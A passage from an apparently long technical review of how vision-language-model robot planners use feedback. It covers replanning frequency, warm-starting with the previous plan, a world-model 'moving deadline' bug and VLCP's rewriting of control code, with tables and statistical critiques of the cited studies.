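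| | Gemini-2.5-flash | 30.0 → 70.8* | 24.0 → 64.6 | 92 → 92 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 8.0 → 60.4* | 2.0 → 45.8 | 72 → 72 |
| YCB-HARD | GPT-4.1-mini | 54.0 → 81.4* | 4.0 → 9.3 | 16 → 14 |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | 70.0 → 88.0* | 24.0 → 26.0 | 32 → 28 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.0 → 2.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 44 → 34 |

Closed-loop planning raised all 12 goal rates, which is unsurprising because it could hardly have lowered them. The two planners start with the same plan and differ only after an action fails, when the open-loop trial has almost certainly lost its chance of placing every object. The size of the gain is more informative, and it varies widely. In YCB-MEDIUM, replanning reached the goal in about 86% of the trials in which GPT-4.1-mini's original plan would have left an object out of place. It did so in about a quarter of such trials for the same model in CUBE-EASY, and in fewer than one in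 ten for Llama in YCB-EASY.

Closed-loop planning did not improve adherence to the ordering rules. Compared with open-loop planning, its share of correct final plans was the same in eight scenarios, higher by one trial in another, and slightly lower in all three YCB-HARD scenarios. None of these differences was significant.

The difference between placing objects and completing tasks is clearest for GPT-4.1-mini in YCB-MEDIUM. The open-loop planner placed every object in 33 of 48 valid trials, and the closed-loop planner did so in 43 of 45, which gives a $z$ of about 3.3. But each planner followed the user's instructions and completed the task in only four trials. The completion rate rose from 8.3% to 8.9% only because the closed-loop planner had fewer valid trials.

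A simple product describes the pattern across the whole table:

$$\text{task completion} \approx \text{goal achieved} \times \text{correct order}$$

The product would be exact if placement and ordering errors were independent, and it comes within five percentage points of the measured figure for both planners in every scenario. For Gemini in YCB-MEDIUM with replanning, it gives 0.708 × 0.92, or 65.1%, against a measured 64.6%. Replanning after failures improves placement but not ordering, so the product cannot exceed the share of correctly ordered plans. Gemini could rise from 24.0% to 64.6% because 92% of its plans had a valid order. Even with perfect placement, GPT-4.1-mini would have reached only about 10%.

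Task completion rose by 15.1 points on average, less than the goal rate did, and only four of the increases are significant by the same z-test. Two of those are for Gemini and Llama in YCB-MEDIUM, where both models usually got the order right but the locations wrong.

The open-loop results also show that a model's performance is hard to predict from a related task. Llama placed all the boxes in 86% of its CUBE-EASY trials but all the household objects in only 12% of its YCB-EASY trials. Gemini did better with the household objects, placing them all in 58% of trials, compared with 16% for the boxes. The labels "easy" and "hard" refer to reasoning about the task and are of little use in predicting whether a given model can fit seven objects in a basket.

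GPT-4.1-mini ordered the objects correctly in all 50 YCB-EASY plans but in only five YCB-MEDIUM plans. Gemini's correct plans fell only from 96% to 92%. The softball rule is a likely cause of GPT-4.1-mini's drop, because the other rules are nearly the same in both tasks. In YCB-EASY, the baseball may go in before or after the tuna can. The softball rule allows only one of these orders, and the model has to combine rules to work out which. However, the published rates do not show which rule a plan broke, and the extra destination may also have contributed.

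### Collisions produce an error signal and ordering mistakes do not

The experiment's design suggests why feedback corrected errors in placement but not in order. This explanation is inferred from how the loop works, since no trial varied the kind of feedback.

A feedback controller compares a measurement with a reference and acts on the difference. When the model chooses an occupied spot for the softball, the motion planner makes this comparison by checking the path against the positions of all the objects. It finds a collision and marks the action as failed. The failure triggers a new plan, and the prompt identifies the failed action.

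No component checks the sequence of actions against the ordering rules. If the model puts the orange straight after the lemon, both actions succeed, and the prompt for any later plan lists them as successful. The closed-loop planner in this comparison replans only after a failure, so a plan with reachable locations but the wrong order runs to the end uncorrected.

Even when another failure triggers a new plan, the model gets no sign that the order is wrong. The prompt contains the rules, the earlier actions in sequence, and an instruction to reason about all the constraints, but the model has to find the violation unaided in a plan it wrote from the same rules.

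The study scored how often a new plan repairs a wrong order and how often it spoils a correct one. In YCB-MEDIUM, with replanning only after failures, both scores were zero for all three models. GPT-4.1-mini had many chances to repair an order. The robot failed to place all the objects in 15 of the model's 48 open-loop trials, and only five of the model's 50 original plans had a valid order, so most of its new plans must have started from a wrong one. The new plans moved the objects to better locations, but the order was still wrong.

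Some of those mistakes were probably beyond repair by the time a later failure was reported. A robot that has put down the lemon and then the orange can move the softball to another spot, but it cannot change which fruit it put down second. The order of the remaining objects could still have improved, but the zero repair rate indicates that any improvement was not enough to satisfy the rules.

On YCB-HARD, by contrast, new plans sometimes corrected the order and sometimes spoiled it. Gemini's new plans corrected a wrong order at a rate of 9.1% and spoiled a correct one at a rate of 20.0%, and its share of correct final plans fell from 32% to 28%. The wording of the rules may have contributed. "Lemon should not be placed first" is clear at the start of the task, but a model replanning halfway through could take "first" to mean the first action of the new plan.

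Feedback can therefore correct an error only if a sensor or program detects it while correction is still possible. Here, a program could have compared each plan with the ordering rules before the arm moved, as the systems that check plans against formal rules do.

### How far the result applies

Failures were unusually easy to detect reliably in the simulation because the model always received the objects' true positions and the motion planner accurately reported failed actions. A real robot has to infer positions and failures from its sensors. If it made errors such as the false success reports in Huang and colleagues' kitchen, replanning might rescue fewer trials than it did here.

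There is also reason to expect replanning to help more on real hardware. In a static simulation, most failures come from the plan itself, typically from an impossible location. On real hardware, grippers slip and people move objects, causing failures that a perfect first plan could not have avoided and that an open-loop planner cannot correct. The 21.7 points are an estimate for one kind of error under good conditions, and the figure for a real kitchen could be higher or lower.

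The comparison does not separate the value of the information from the value of another attempt, because only the closed-loop planner could query the model again. At a temperature of zero, repeating an identical query would mostly produce the same bad location, so a second attempt alone probably explains little of the difference. But the new prompt has a changed scene, a record of the failure and an instruction to think about its cause, any of which might have helped.

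The statistics also have weaknesses, though these do not undermine the main result. The z-test treats the two sets of trials as independent, although they share starting conditions and first plans. Ignoring that link usually makes a test too cautious, so some real gains may not have reached significance. The excluded trials are a bigger concern in scenarios such as GPT-4.1-mini in YCB-HARD, where 43 of 50 closed-loop trials were valid. For the same model in YCB-MEDIUM, the worst case is that all five missing closed-loop trials would have failed and both missing open-loop trials would have succeeded. The goal rates would then be 86% for closed-loop and 70% for open-loop, a gain just short of significance.

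The robot had only two actions, picking and placing. Wang and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other actions because nothing in the set-up is specific to these two. This is plausible for the planner, which handles any named action in the same way, but less so for the feedback. A motion planner can reject a bad placement before the arm moves, so the failure does no harm and the robot can try again. A robot that pours too much oil into a pan has followed a valid path, so it gets no failure report, and it cannot take the oil back.

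The models also worked zero-shot, with no training or worked examples for these tasks, and the team did little to optimise the prompts. Li and Kingsford's liquid-mixing tests show how much a better prompt can matter. A prompt that required the model to list the objects in order and check each rule might have improved GPT-4.1-mini's 10%.

Newer models have since replaced all three, and they probably make fewer ordering mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about twelve times as many of Corrêa and colleagues' competition tasks as GPT-4.1, a larger version of one of the models tested here. A planner that nearly always gets the order right would turn most of its extra placements into completed tasks, as Gemini did in YCB-MEDIUM.

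Progress on written problems may not carry over to physical scenes. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests three complex tasks in simulated scenes and, separately, four of the basic skills they require. Even the best VLMs had pronounced weaknesses in some of these skills, which severely limited their scores on the complex tasks. The exact percentages in the table are specific to three superseded models, but the reason for the split between placement and order also applies to newer ones. A stronger model will break the rules less often, but if the loop reports only failed actions, the model will still get no error to correct when it breaks one.

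## How often to replan, and whether to show the model its last plan

The closed-loop planner in the last comparison wrote a new plan only when an action failed. Wang and colleagues also tested planners that replan on a schedule and planners that replan without seeing their previous plan. They took both variables from MPC, where the interval between replans is called the control horizon and reusing the last plan is called warm-starting. They concluded that the frequency of replanning matters little in these tasks, provided that the model sees its last plan, although engineers generally expect more frequent replanning to help because the robot then acts on fresher information. Their appendix tables give stronger evidence that seeing the last plan matters than that frequency doesn't.

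### Three control horizons

The team compared three control horizons for a task of $k$ actions. With the short horizon, the robot replans after every two actions, which normally means after every object. With the half horizon, it replans after $k/2$ actions. With the full horizon, it runs each plan to the end, as in the last comparison. With all three, it also replans whenever an action fails.

The cap on model queries, which is $2k/N$ for a control horizon of $N$ and includes the first plan, allows $k$ queries for the short horizon, four for the half and two for the full. In a task of 14 actions, the limits work out as follows:

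| Horizon | Actions between plans | Plans needed if nothing fails | Query limit | Queries left for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 14 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Half | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Short | 2 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

The team capped the queries because a VLM can make a new mistake every time it answers, and set a higher cap for shorter horizons to avoid handicapping them. As a side effect, shown in the last column, a robot can recover from about seven failed actions with the short horizon but only one with the full horizon. Any advantage of the short horizon may therefore come from the extra retries as well as from seeing the scene more often.

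### Completion rates at each horizon

The table gives the task completion rate, which counts both placement and order, in per cent.

| Environment | Model | Full | Half | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE-EASY | GPT-4.1-mini | 62.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | 34.0 | 54.0 | 78.0 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 79.6 | 66.0 | 30.6 |
| YCB-EASY | GPT-4.1-mini | 64.6 | 69.4 | 89.4 |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | 72.0 | 91.8 | 93.9 |
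| | Llama-4-Maverick | 18.0 | 23.9 | 37.0 |
| YCB-MEDIUM | GPT-4.1-mini | 8.9 | 11.4 | 17.9 |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | 64.6 | 77.1 | 89.6 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 45.8 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| YCB-HARD | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.3 | 10.9 | 13.5 |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | 26.0 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | | 40 | 50 | 55 |

The short horizon had the highest rate in 10 of the 12 scenarios, but Wang and colleagues found only two of those leads statistically significant. They concluded that a shorter horizon is not always better and does not meaningfully improve overall performance.

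The short horizon is plainly "not always better", since Llama did far worse with it in CUBE-EASY. The claim that the horizon makes little difference is weaker. By the same z-test, the short horizon is significantly better than the full horizon in seven scenarios and significantly worse in one. The half horizon came second in all ten scenarios where the short horizon did best, and the test gives only two significant differences between the short and half horizons.

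A non-significant result from 50 trials per planner is also poor evidence that two planners are equally good. If their true completion rates were 50% and 65%, a test of that size would detect the difference only about one time in three. To reliably detect the average five-point gap between the half and short horizons, the team would have needed more than a thousand trials per planner.

Testing each scenario separately ignores whether the differences point the same way across scenarios. In ten of the twelve scenarios, completion rises when the horizon is shortened from full to half, and again from half to short. If the short and full horizons were equally good, the chance of the short one doing better in at least 10 of the 11 scenarios where they differ would be about 1 in 170. This calculation treats the scenarios as independent, which is a generous assumption because the same three models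 appear in all four environments.

More trials were excluded when replanning was more frequent: 20 of 600 with the full horizon, 23 with the half and 48 with the short. Counting all of these as failures still gives rising completion rates of about 40%, 49% and 53%, so the exclusions do not explain the trend.

In these figures, the short horizon does better for most pairings of model and task, at least under this query cap, but the figures can't show why. A fairer test of frequency would give all three planners the same number of retries after failures and vary only how often they make scheduled plans.

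### When a new plan is worse than the old one

Llama's results in CUBE-EASY show the opposite pattern. It completed 39 of 49 valid trials with the full horizon and 15 of 49 with the short horizon, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The share of trials in which all seven boxes reached the basket fell from 96% with the full horizon to 33% with the short one. Ordering mistakes did not cause the drop, since 90% of the final plans with the short horizon obeyed the rules.

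Llama's first plans were unusually good in this task. Without any replanning, they placed every box in 86% of trials. Each scheduled replan then gave the model a chance to change locations that already worked. The prompt explicitly allows the model to return the rest of the old plan unchanged, but nothing in the software checks that a changed plan is an improvement. Suppose each of the six scheduled revisions had a 15% chance of turning a workable arrangement into an unworkable one, and later retries rescued none of them. The success rate would then be

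$$0.86 \times 0.85^6 \approx 0.32,$$

which is close to the measured 33%. The 15% is a fitted number that no one has measured, but it illustrates how a modest error rate per revision can destroy a good plan.

An MPC solver is partly protected against this because it can compare the cost of a new plan with the cost of the rest of the old one and keep the one with the lower cost. A VLM provides no cost to compare, and its latest plan replaces the previous one by default.

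New plans also changed the order of the objects, which sometimes improved the plan and sometimes made it worse. Wang and colleagues count a positive logical correction when a new plan breaks fewer rules than the previous one, and a negative one when it breaks more. A new plan that breaks two rules instead of three counts as a positive correction, even though it still fails the task. They divide each count by the number of opportunities for such a change.

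Gemini in YCB-HARD benefited most from shorter horizons. Its share of correctly ordered final plans rose from 28% with the full horizon to 64% with the half and 74% with the short. The robot received no report that a rule had been broken, so the model must have found the errors by rereading the rules. This qualifies the earlier finding that replanning does not fix ordering mistakes, which came from a planner that could replan only once, and only after an action failed.

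In YCB-EASY, all 50 of GPT-4.1-mini's first plans were in a valid order, so scheduled replanning could not improve the order and could only make it worse. The number of final plans in a valid order fell to 41 with the half horizon and 46 with the short horizon. The completion rate still rose, because the new plans corrected enough bad locations to outweigh the damage to the order.

Wang and colleagues infer from such mixed results that a planner's logical performance depends more on the model than on the control horizon. This fits the averages, with 66% of final plans correct at the full and half horizons and 71% at the short one, while individual models range from 10% to 100%. The horizon has a clearer effect on placement, where the average success rate rises from 64% with the full horizon to 72% with the half, but only to 73% with the short, partly because of Llama's collapse.

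### Warm-starting in a solver and in a prompt

In MPC, warm-starting mainly saves time. Suppose the controller has planned three moves for the gripper and made the first. The solver adds one more move to the remaining two and starts its search from that plan, which is usually close to the next solution. Proofs of recursive feasibility use the same shifted plan to show that at least one safe plan still exists. The linear problem described at the start, with a positive penalty on every command, has exactly one best plan. A solver that runs to the end will find it from any starting point, so a bad initial guess only adds computation.

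Including the previous plan in the prompt can change the VLM's answer. The VLM may keep the old plan, repair one step, or copy its mistakes.

To measure the effect, the team ran the half and short horizons again without the previous plan or its record of successes and failures. The model received new images and current object positions, and wrote a plan from scratch each time. Averaged over the twelve scenarios, the six planners in the study compare as follows:

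| Planner | All objects placed | Task completed | Final plan in correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 42% | 25% | 67% |
| Full horizon, with previous plan | 64% | 40% | 66% |
| Half horizon, with previous plan | 72% | 50% | 66% |
| Short horizon, with previous plan | 73% | 55% | 71% |
| Half horizon, without previous plan | 46% | 26% | 54% |
| Short horizon, without previous plan | 46% | 32% | 61% |

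Two horizons in twelve scenarios give 24 comparisons. Warm-starting had a higher completion rate in 21 of them, and the difference was significant in 13. Of the other three, one is a tie at zero and two are losses, neither significant, though Wang and colleagues count all three as wins for planning from scratch. They report an average improvement of 28.2 percentage points, but that average covers only the 21 comparisons that warm-starting won. Over all 24, the average is 24.0 points. The effect is large either way, and it is the best-supported result in the study.

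The half-horizon planner without its previous plan had up to four queries and fresh images, but it completed only 26% of tasks, compared with 25% for a robot that planned once and used no new images. An extra attempt with a new image evidently helped very little on average. The model also needed a record of what it had been trying to do and how that had gone.

### Collapses without the previous plan

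In some scenarios, replanning from scratch was far worse than never replanning. In CUBE-EASY, Llama placed all the boxes in 86% of open-loop trials but in none with the short horizon and no history. In YCB-MEDIUM with the short horizon, Llama placed every object in 86% of trials with the previous plan and 0% without it. Gemini fell from 84% to 18% in CUBE-EASY, and GPT-4.1-mini from 54% to 2% in YCB-HARD.

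Wang and colleagues attribute these collapses to each plan being an independent query when the model has no history, which makes the chance of an unbroken run of successful actions shrink geometrically, and faster when the robot replans more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because an open-loop plan also needs an unbroken run of 14 or 16 successful actions.

Two further causes are plausible. First, an open-loop plan chooses all seven spots in the basket together, so they can fit each other, while a model that replans from scratch with three boxes already in the basket may choose an arrangement that needs those boxes to be elsewhere. Second, after a rejected placement, the scene looks almost the same and the prompt doesn't mention the failure, so with the temperature at zero the model may choose the same impossible spot again until the queries run out. The published rates are not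 enough to tell these causes apart.

History also helps the model follow the ordering rules. In control theory, a state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. The rules concern the sequence in which objects go into the basket, but a picture shows only which objects are inside. Without its previous plan, the model has no record of the last action, so if the baseball is in the basket and the tuna can is on the table, it has to deduce from the rules that the tuna can must go next. In YCB-EASY with the half horizon, Gemini's share of correctly ordered final plans was 34% without the previous plan and 90% with it.

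### Fewer new mistakes and fewer corrections

Showing the model its last plan, called warm-starting, makes it more conservative. With the half horizon, warm-starting cut the average rate of negative logical corrections from 13.0% to 5.0% and the rate of positive ones from 12.5% to 7.4%. With the short horizon, the negative rate fell from 7.0% to 3.6% and the positive rate from 24.7% to 14.0%.

The reduction in new violations is the more consistent effect. It appears in 21 of the 24 comparisons and is significant in 14, whereas planning from scratch produced more corrections in 16 comparisons, six of them significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that the previous plan biases the model towards repeating it, even though the prompt tells the model to reason about the task again.

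This bias is useful when the first plan is good, as it was for Gemini in YCB-EASY. In YCB-MEDIUM, by contrast, only five of GPT-4.1-mini's 50 first plans obeyed the rules, so in most trials the previous plan was a bad example. With the short horizon, the model completed 18% of its valid trials when shown its previous plan and 33% when not. The difference is not significant, but hiding the plan would be expected to help in these conditions. Both real losses for warm-starting come from this scenario.

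The experiment supplied several kinds of information together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Without warm-starting, the prompt omits the previous actions, their execution statuses and the reason for replanning. It also tells the model to start from scratch, whereas the warm-started prompt lets it keep what remains of the plan. Wang and colleagues think the failure reports are important for placement, which fits the pattern in the table. Testing this would take at least two more versions of the prompt, one with the plan but no statuses and one with the statuses but no plan. If most of the benefit came from the failure reports, an engineer could include those and leave out a badly ordered plan.

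Missing trials severely affect one comparison. For Gemini in YCB-MEDIUM with the short horizon and no history, only 24 of 50 trials were valid, and the robot completed the task in 12 of them. If all 26 excluded trials had succeeded, the success rate would be 76%, and the 90% rate with warm-starting would no longer be significantly higher. No other condition lost as many trials, and the overall advantage of warm-starting does not depend on this comparison.

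### Frequent replanning in control theory

Standard MPC applies only the first input of each plan, so a control horizon of one might seem to be the theoretical ideal. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, showed that the theory is less simple. They studied controllers that plan $N$ steps ahead, apply the first $m$ inputs and then plan again, without a terminal set at the end of the plan. Their theorem limits the total cost of running such a controller:

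$$\text{total cost} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha_{N,m}} \times \text{lowest possible total cost}.$$

A value of $\alpha_{N,m}$ near 1 guarantees nearly optimal control, while a value of zero or below gives no guarantee. For systems whose cost can be made to fall exponentially over time, Grüne and colleagues proved that $\alpha_{N,m}$ is at least as large as $\alpha_{N,1}$ for every $m$, so replanning at every step never gives a stronger guarantee than waiting longer.

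Suppose that, from any state, the best achievable total cost is at most ten times the smallest possible cost of a single step. The theorem then guarantees stability for a controller that applies one input per plan if it plans at least 23 steps ahead. A controller that applies half of each plan needs to plan only 14 steps ahead.

These worst-case guarantees assume that the system behaves exactly as the model predicts. The formula leaves out the value of an early measurement when a gripper slips. The theorem therefore isn't a reason to use long horizons for robots, but it does show that replanning more often doesn't always give a better guarantee.

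### LePlanner and the moving deadline

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) reports a practical case of harmful replanning. Its controller uses a world model and no language model. The world model is a network trained to predict how a scene will change after an action, with each image compressed to a list of 192 numbers. The controller produces a plan of 25 small actions in five blocks, the world model predicts the outcome of each block, and the controller uses the predictions to revise its plan three times. The system then executes one or more blocks and plans again.

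One test was PushT, a simulated task in which a small agent pushes a T-shaped object to a target position and angle. An early version of the controller succeeded in 88% of 50 episodes when it executed all five blocks before replanning, and in 52% when it replanned after every block. Bansal and colleagues first suspected a bug, because in MPC theory replanning more often should not hurt. They ruled out six other explanations before they found the cause in the training objective.

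That objective set the deadline for reaching the goal at the end of the plan. Consider a goal only one block away, and two plans with these predicted distances from the goal after each block:

| Plan | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Arrives at once and stays | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

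An objective that scores only the final distance gives the two plans the same score. The object still reaches the goal if the system executes the whole late plan. But if the system replans after every block, each new plan sets the deadline five blocks away again, and the object can keep approaching the goal without ever arriving. Bansal and colleagues call this horizon-reset procrastination.

They described the loop with a simple recurrence, in which $D_n$ is the distance to the goal after $n$ replans:

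$$D_{n+1} = 0.579\,D_n + 0.041 .$$

Each cycle removes 42% of the remaining distance and adds a fixed 0.041. The distance settles where the two cancel, at $0.041/(1-0.579) \approx 0.097$, which appears to be outside the region that counts as success. More time could not help, and the success rate stayed at about 50% when the team raised the limit from 50 actions to 200.

The repair changed only the training objective. The recordings used for training show when each goal was reached, so the new objective scores the distance at that moment and then rewards staying near the goal. The controller now succeeded in 94% of episodes when it replanned after every block and in 88% when it executed the whole plan. The gap between those two figures is within the noise of 50 episodes, but the rise from 52% to 94% is well outside it. (The paper's headline figure of 98% is the best of eleven random selections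 of test episodes, whose average was 94.5%.)

The old and new controllers had the same architecture, world model and replanning interval. Replanning was harmful only with the old objective, because it didn't give successive plans a consistent aim. For a VLM, the prompt takes the place of the objective. Wang and colleagues avoid a moving deadline by asking for a complete plan to the end of the task every time. The closest thing to a moving deadline is the ambiguous YCB-HARD rule about what goes "first".

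### Evidence from other language-model agents

Experiments with language models in games also differ on how often to replan. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like search through a partly hidden graph. The model chose an action at every step but wrote a new plan only at fixed intervals. Over 100 runs in each game, intermediate intervals worked best. Planning at every step was worse, and in the graph search it caused the most backtracking.

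Paglieri and colleagues explain the result with a cost that grows with the planning frequency $f$ and shrinks with the average plan quality $Q$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$C_{\text{instability}} \propto f\,(1-Q).$$

They offer this as a concept and did not fit it to data, but it captures the idea that frequent replanning should harm a weak planner more than a strong one, because a weak planner's successive plans are more likely to contradict each other. Gemini's gains and Llama's losses in the tabletop tasks match this idea, but Llama gained from the short horizon in two other environments.

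In *PilotRL* (2025), by contrast, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did best in BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks with written instructions, when it updated its plan at every step. When it updated only every fifth step, its success rate dropped by 14.96% and it took longer routes. However, the model was also trained with updates at every step, so the comparison may favour that schedule.

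No single replanning interval suits all these systems. The best interval depends on how quickly the plan goes out of date and how often the planner replaces a good plan with a worse one, and both vary with the model and the task.

### Choosing a schedule for a robot

The evidence is strong enough to give a VLM its previous plan and a record of successes and failures by default. An engineer should still check how often the model's first plans are right. If those plans usually break the same rule, showing the model its old plan may do harm, and the failure reports alone may work better.

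Wang and colleagues advise choosing a control horizon short enough for the robot to react as its task requires, but not replanning as often as computation permits. Their average results in static scenes support replanning more often than this, but Llama's fall from 80% to 31% shows the danger of adopting a short horizon without testing it. Testing the intended model on the intended task with at least two horizons would have exposed that problem within a few dozen runs.

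Each scheduled plan also takes time, which the tabletop comparison did not measure, and later plans may take longer than early ones. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how the prompt fills up with observations and failure records during a task, which makes replanning slower and its duration less predictable. The paper's system decides at each opportunity whether to call the planner, limits the prompt's length, and sets a deadline for the answer.

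Replanning when something unexpected happens can avoid many of these calls. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replans when the partner's behaviour contradicts what the agent expected. It earned about as much reward as agents that replanned every ten steps or after every completed skill. In most cases it replanned only a few times per episode, while the other agents typically replanned tens of times or more than a hundred times.

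In the tabletop tasks, the full-horizon planner replans only when an action fails, and it did worse on average than planners that replanned on a schedule. Scheduled replanning gave Gemini extra chances to find ordering mistakes, which failed actions do not reveal. A program that checks plans against the rules could make those extra chances unnecessary. The program could also compare each new plan with the remainder of the old one, and keep the old one if the new plan breaks a rule that the old one followed.

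## Rewriting a robot's control code during the task

In the language-model planners described so far, the model chose named actions and fixed software turned them into motion. If that software closes the gripper too high above an object, the model can repeat the pick but can't change how it works. *VLCP* (Vision Language Control Policy; Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by having the model write the control code itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 writes a short Python function that moves a simulated robot arm, then rewrites it every 50 steps of a 500-step episode, with no task-specific training or demonstrations.

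### A fast loop and a slow loop

The function runs at every step and receives the latest measurements: the joint angles, the position of the hand and the positions of the relevant objects. It also receives a matrix called the Jacobian, $J$, which relates small changes in the seven joint angles, $\Delta q$, to the resulting movement of the hand, $\Delta x$:

$$\Delta x \approx J\,\Delta q .$$

The code uses this relation in reverse. It computes where the hand should go and the joint changes that would take it there, then returns a target angle for each joint. This is the fast loop, in which the function gets new numbers at each step and can respond if the arm lags behind or an object shifts.

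The slow loop runs once per block of 50 steps. GPT-5.5 receives the current measurements, camera images from now and from the start of the last block, its previous code and the commands that code produced. It then writes a new function. The control horizon is therefore 50 steps, and VLCP always warm-starts. The prompt limits each function to the next phase of the task, such as closing the gripper, whereas the planner that Wang and colleagues tested wrote a plan to the end of the task.

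The fast loop can't repair a mistake in the function's logic, which only a change to the code can fix. In one episode, GPT-5.5 wrote code for picking up a box of chocolate pudding that set the hand's height to 23.5 cm for the approach and 11.8 cm for the grasp. If the code had set the grasp height to 15 cm, too high for the fingers to reach the box, the fast loop would still have brought the hand there, corrected any disturbance on the way, and closed the fingers above the box.

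### One missed grasp

Naouali and colleagues show such a failure in another pudding episode. The first function reaches for the box, closes the gripper short of it and lifts nothing. At the next block boundary, the model receives evidence of the miss and writes a new function that approaches the box again, grasps it and lifts it. The pudding ends up in the basket, so the task succeeds. In one of the recovered episodes, GPT-5.5 wrote in its code that the previous block had "closed before the hand got low enough".

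A function could also contain its own retry. It receives the height of the pudding box at every step, so a few lines of code could check whether the box had risen with the hand and start again if it had not. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, similarly notes that a program can recover from a slipped object without the model if it already has a branch for that case, and that otherwise the model has to step in.

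### Results on 57 tasks

Naouali and colleagues ran 57 tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. They ran each task once with a new function every 50 steps and once with a single function for the whole episode. The single-query planner is open-loop, although its function still reads the measurements at every step. The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals recomputed from the counts.

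| Task family | Single query | Interval | Query every 50 steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object picks | 1 of 10 (10.0%) | 1.8–40.4% | 6 of 10 (60.0%) | 31.3–83.2% |
| Kitchen scenes | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 0.6–16.7% | 10 of 30 (33.3%) | 19.2–51.2% |
| Living-room scenes | 0 of 17 (0.0%) | 0.0–18.4% | 4 of 17 (23.5%) | 9.6–47.3% |
| All tasks | 2 of 57 (3.5%) | 1.0–11.9% | 20 of 57 (35.1%) | 24.0–48.1% |

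Naouali and colleagues state that the intervals do not overlap in any family. That is true of the kitchen scenes and the pooled result, but not of the other two families. They used the Wilson interval, which suits small samples. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

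For the object picks, this gives

$$\frac{6}{10}:\ \frac{0.792 \pm 0.359}{1.384} = 0.313 \text{ to } 0.832, \qquad \frac{1}{10}:\ \frac{0.292 \pm 0.267}{1.384} = 0.018 \text{ to } 0.404 ,$$

so the two intervals share the range from 31% to 40%.

Rewriting could have made a difference even where the intervals overlap. By Fisher's exact test, if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time for the object picks, 10% for the living-room scenes and 0.6% for the kitchen scenes. The overall gain is well beyond chance, but its size is uncertain. The paper's "tenfold" improvement is measured against two successes in the single-query runs, and a third would have made it less than sevenfold.

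Because VLCP attempted each task only once, we also can't tell which tasks it does reliably and which it completed by luck. In a further test, the team ran six of the ten object-pick tasks ten times each. VLCP succeeded in 40% of these runs, compared with 60% in the single runs of all ten tasks. Its success rate stayed at 40% when the team reworded the instructions. With the new wording, the success rate of VLA-0, a model that another team had trained on demonstrations of these tasks, fell from 97% to 75% overall and from 96% to zero on the butter task.

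GPT-5.5 still needed feedback, although it is much newer than the three models in Wang and colleagues' study. Even with feedback, exact object positions and about ten queries per episode, VLCP failed 37 of the 57 tasks.

### Other explanations for the gap

The 3.5% may understate what one complete program could achieve, because the prompt may have put the single-query version at a disadvantage. The prompt contains an instruction to handle only the next phase of the task, and each of its three worked examples covers a single phase. Naouali and colleagues describe the two versions as identical apart from the interval. If both used this prompt, a model that followed it in the single-query version would write code only to reach the pudding, leaving the robot with nothing useful to do for most of the episode.

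A fixed program can work well if someone has debugged it. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models and VLMs on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 trials per task. For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote and revised their own programs, which succeeded in 88.5% of runs on average. No model matched that rate with a program written in one attempt.

Rewriting the code also gives the model more computation. As Li and colleagues point out, both versions of VLCP receive sensor feedback, so the comparison measures the combined effect of revising the code and making the extra model calls that revision requires. A fairer baseline might let the model use ten queries to improve its program before the arm moves.

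Naouali and colleagues credit the camera images with revealing the missed grasps, but they did not test VLCP without images. The model also receives the object positions as numbers, so it could have detected a miss from a pudding box's height not changing after a lift. Fu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the images were responsible. Text output and error messages from the last program helped most of their models, but adding raw camera images made the results worse. Success rose when a separate VLM described the changes between images in words.

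Results from Fu and colleagues' own system, CaP-Agent0, support the broader claim that revising code during a task helps. After each program finishes, the system describes what changed and generates another program without resetting the scene. It picked up a soda can in 72% of 25 simulated trials, compared with 32% for a program written once. For a radio, the figures were 56% and 24%. CaP-Agent0 also uses a library of tested functions and combines several candidate programs at each turn, so revising the code doesn't account for the whole gain.

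However, CaP-Agent0 is a poor comparison for VLCP's 35.1%. Naouali and colleagues quote a success rate of 18–22% for it on a harder set of tasks, but those figures come from one of three task groups, and the full range is 12–26%. CaP-Agent0 also had to locate the objects with vision software, whereas VLCP got exact positions from the simulator. Real cameras would add errors to those positions, and nobody has yet tested VLCP with them.

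### Recovery and waiting time

To measure recovery, Naouali and colleagues examined logs from 75 pick-and-place episodes with replanning. They counted a failed grasp when, at a block boundary, the hand was within 13 cm of the object, the gripper was closed, and the object was still on the surface. This happened in 55 episodes, and in 15 of them (27.3%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 40%) a later function lifted the object. This percentage is a share of episodes, though the team sometimes describes it as a share of failed grasps, and some episodes may contain several.

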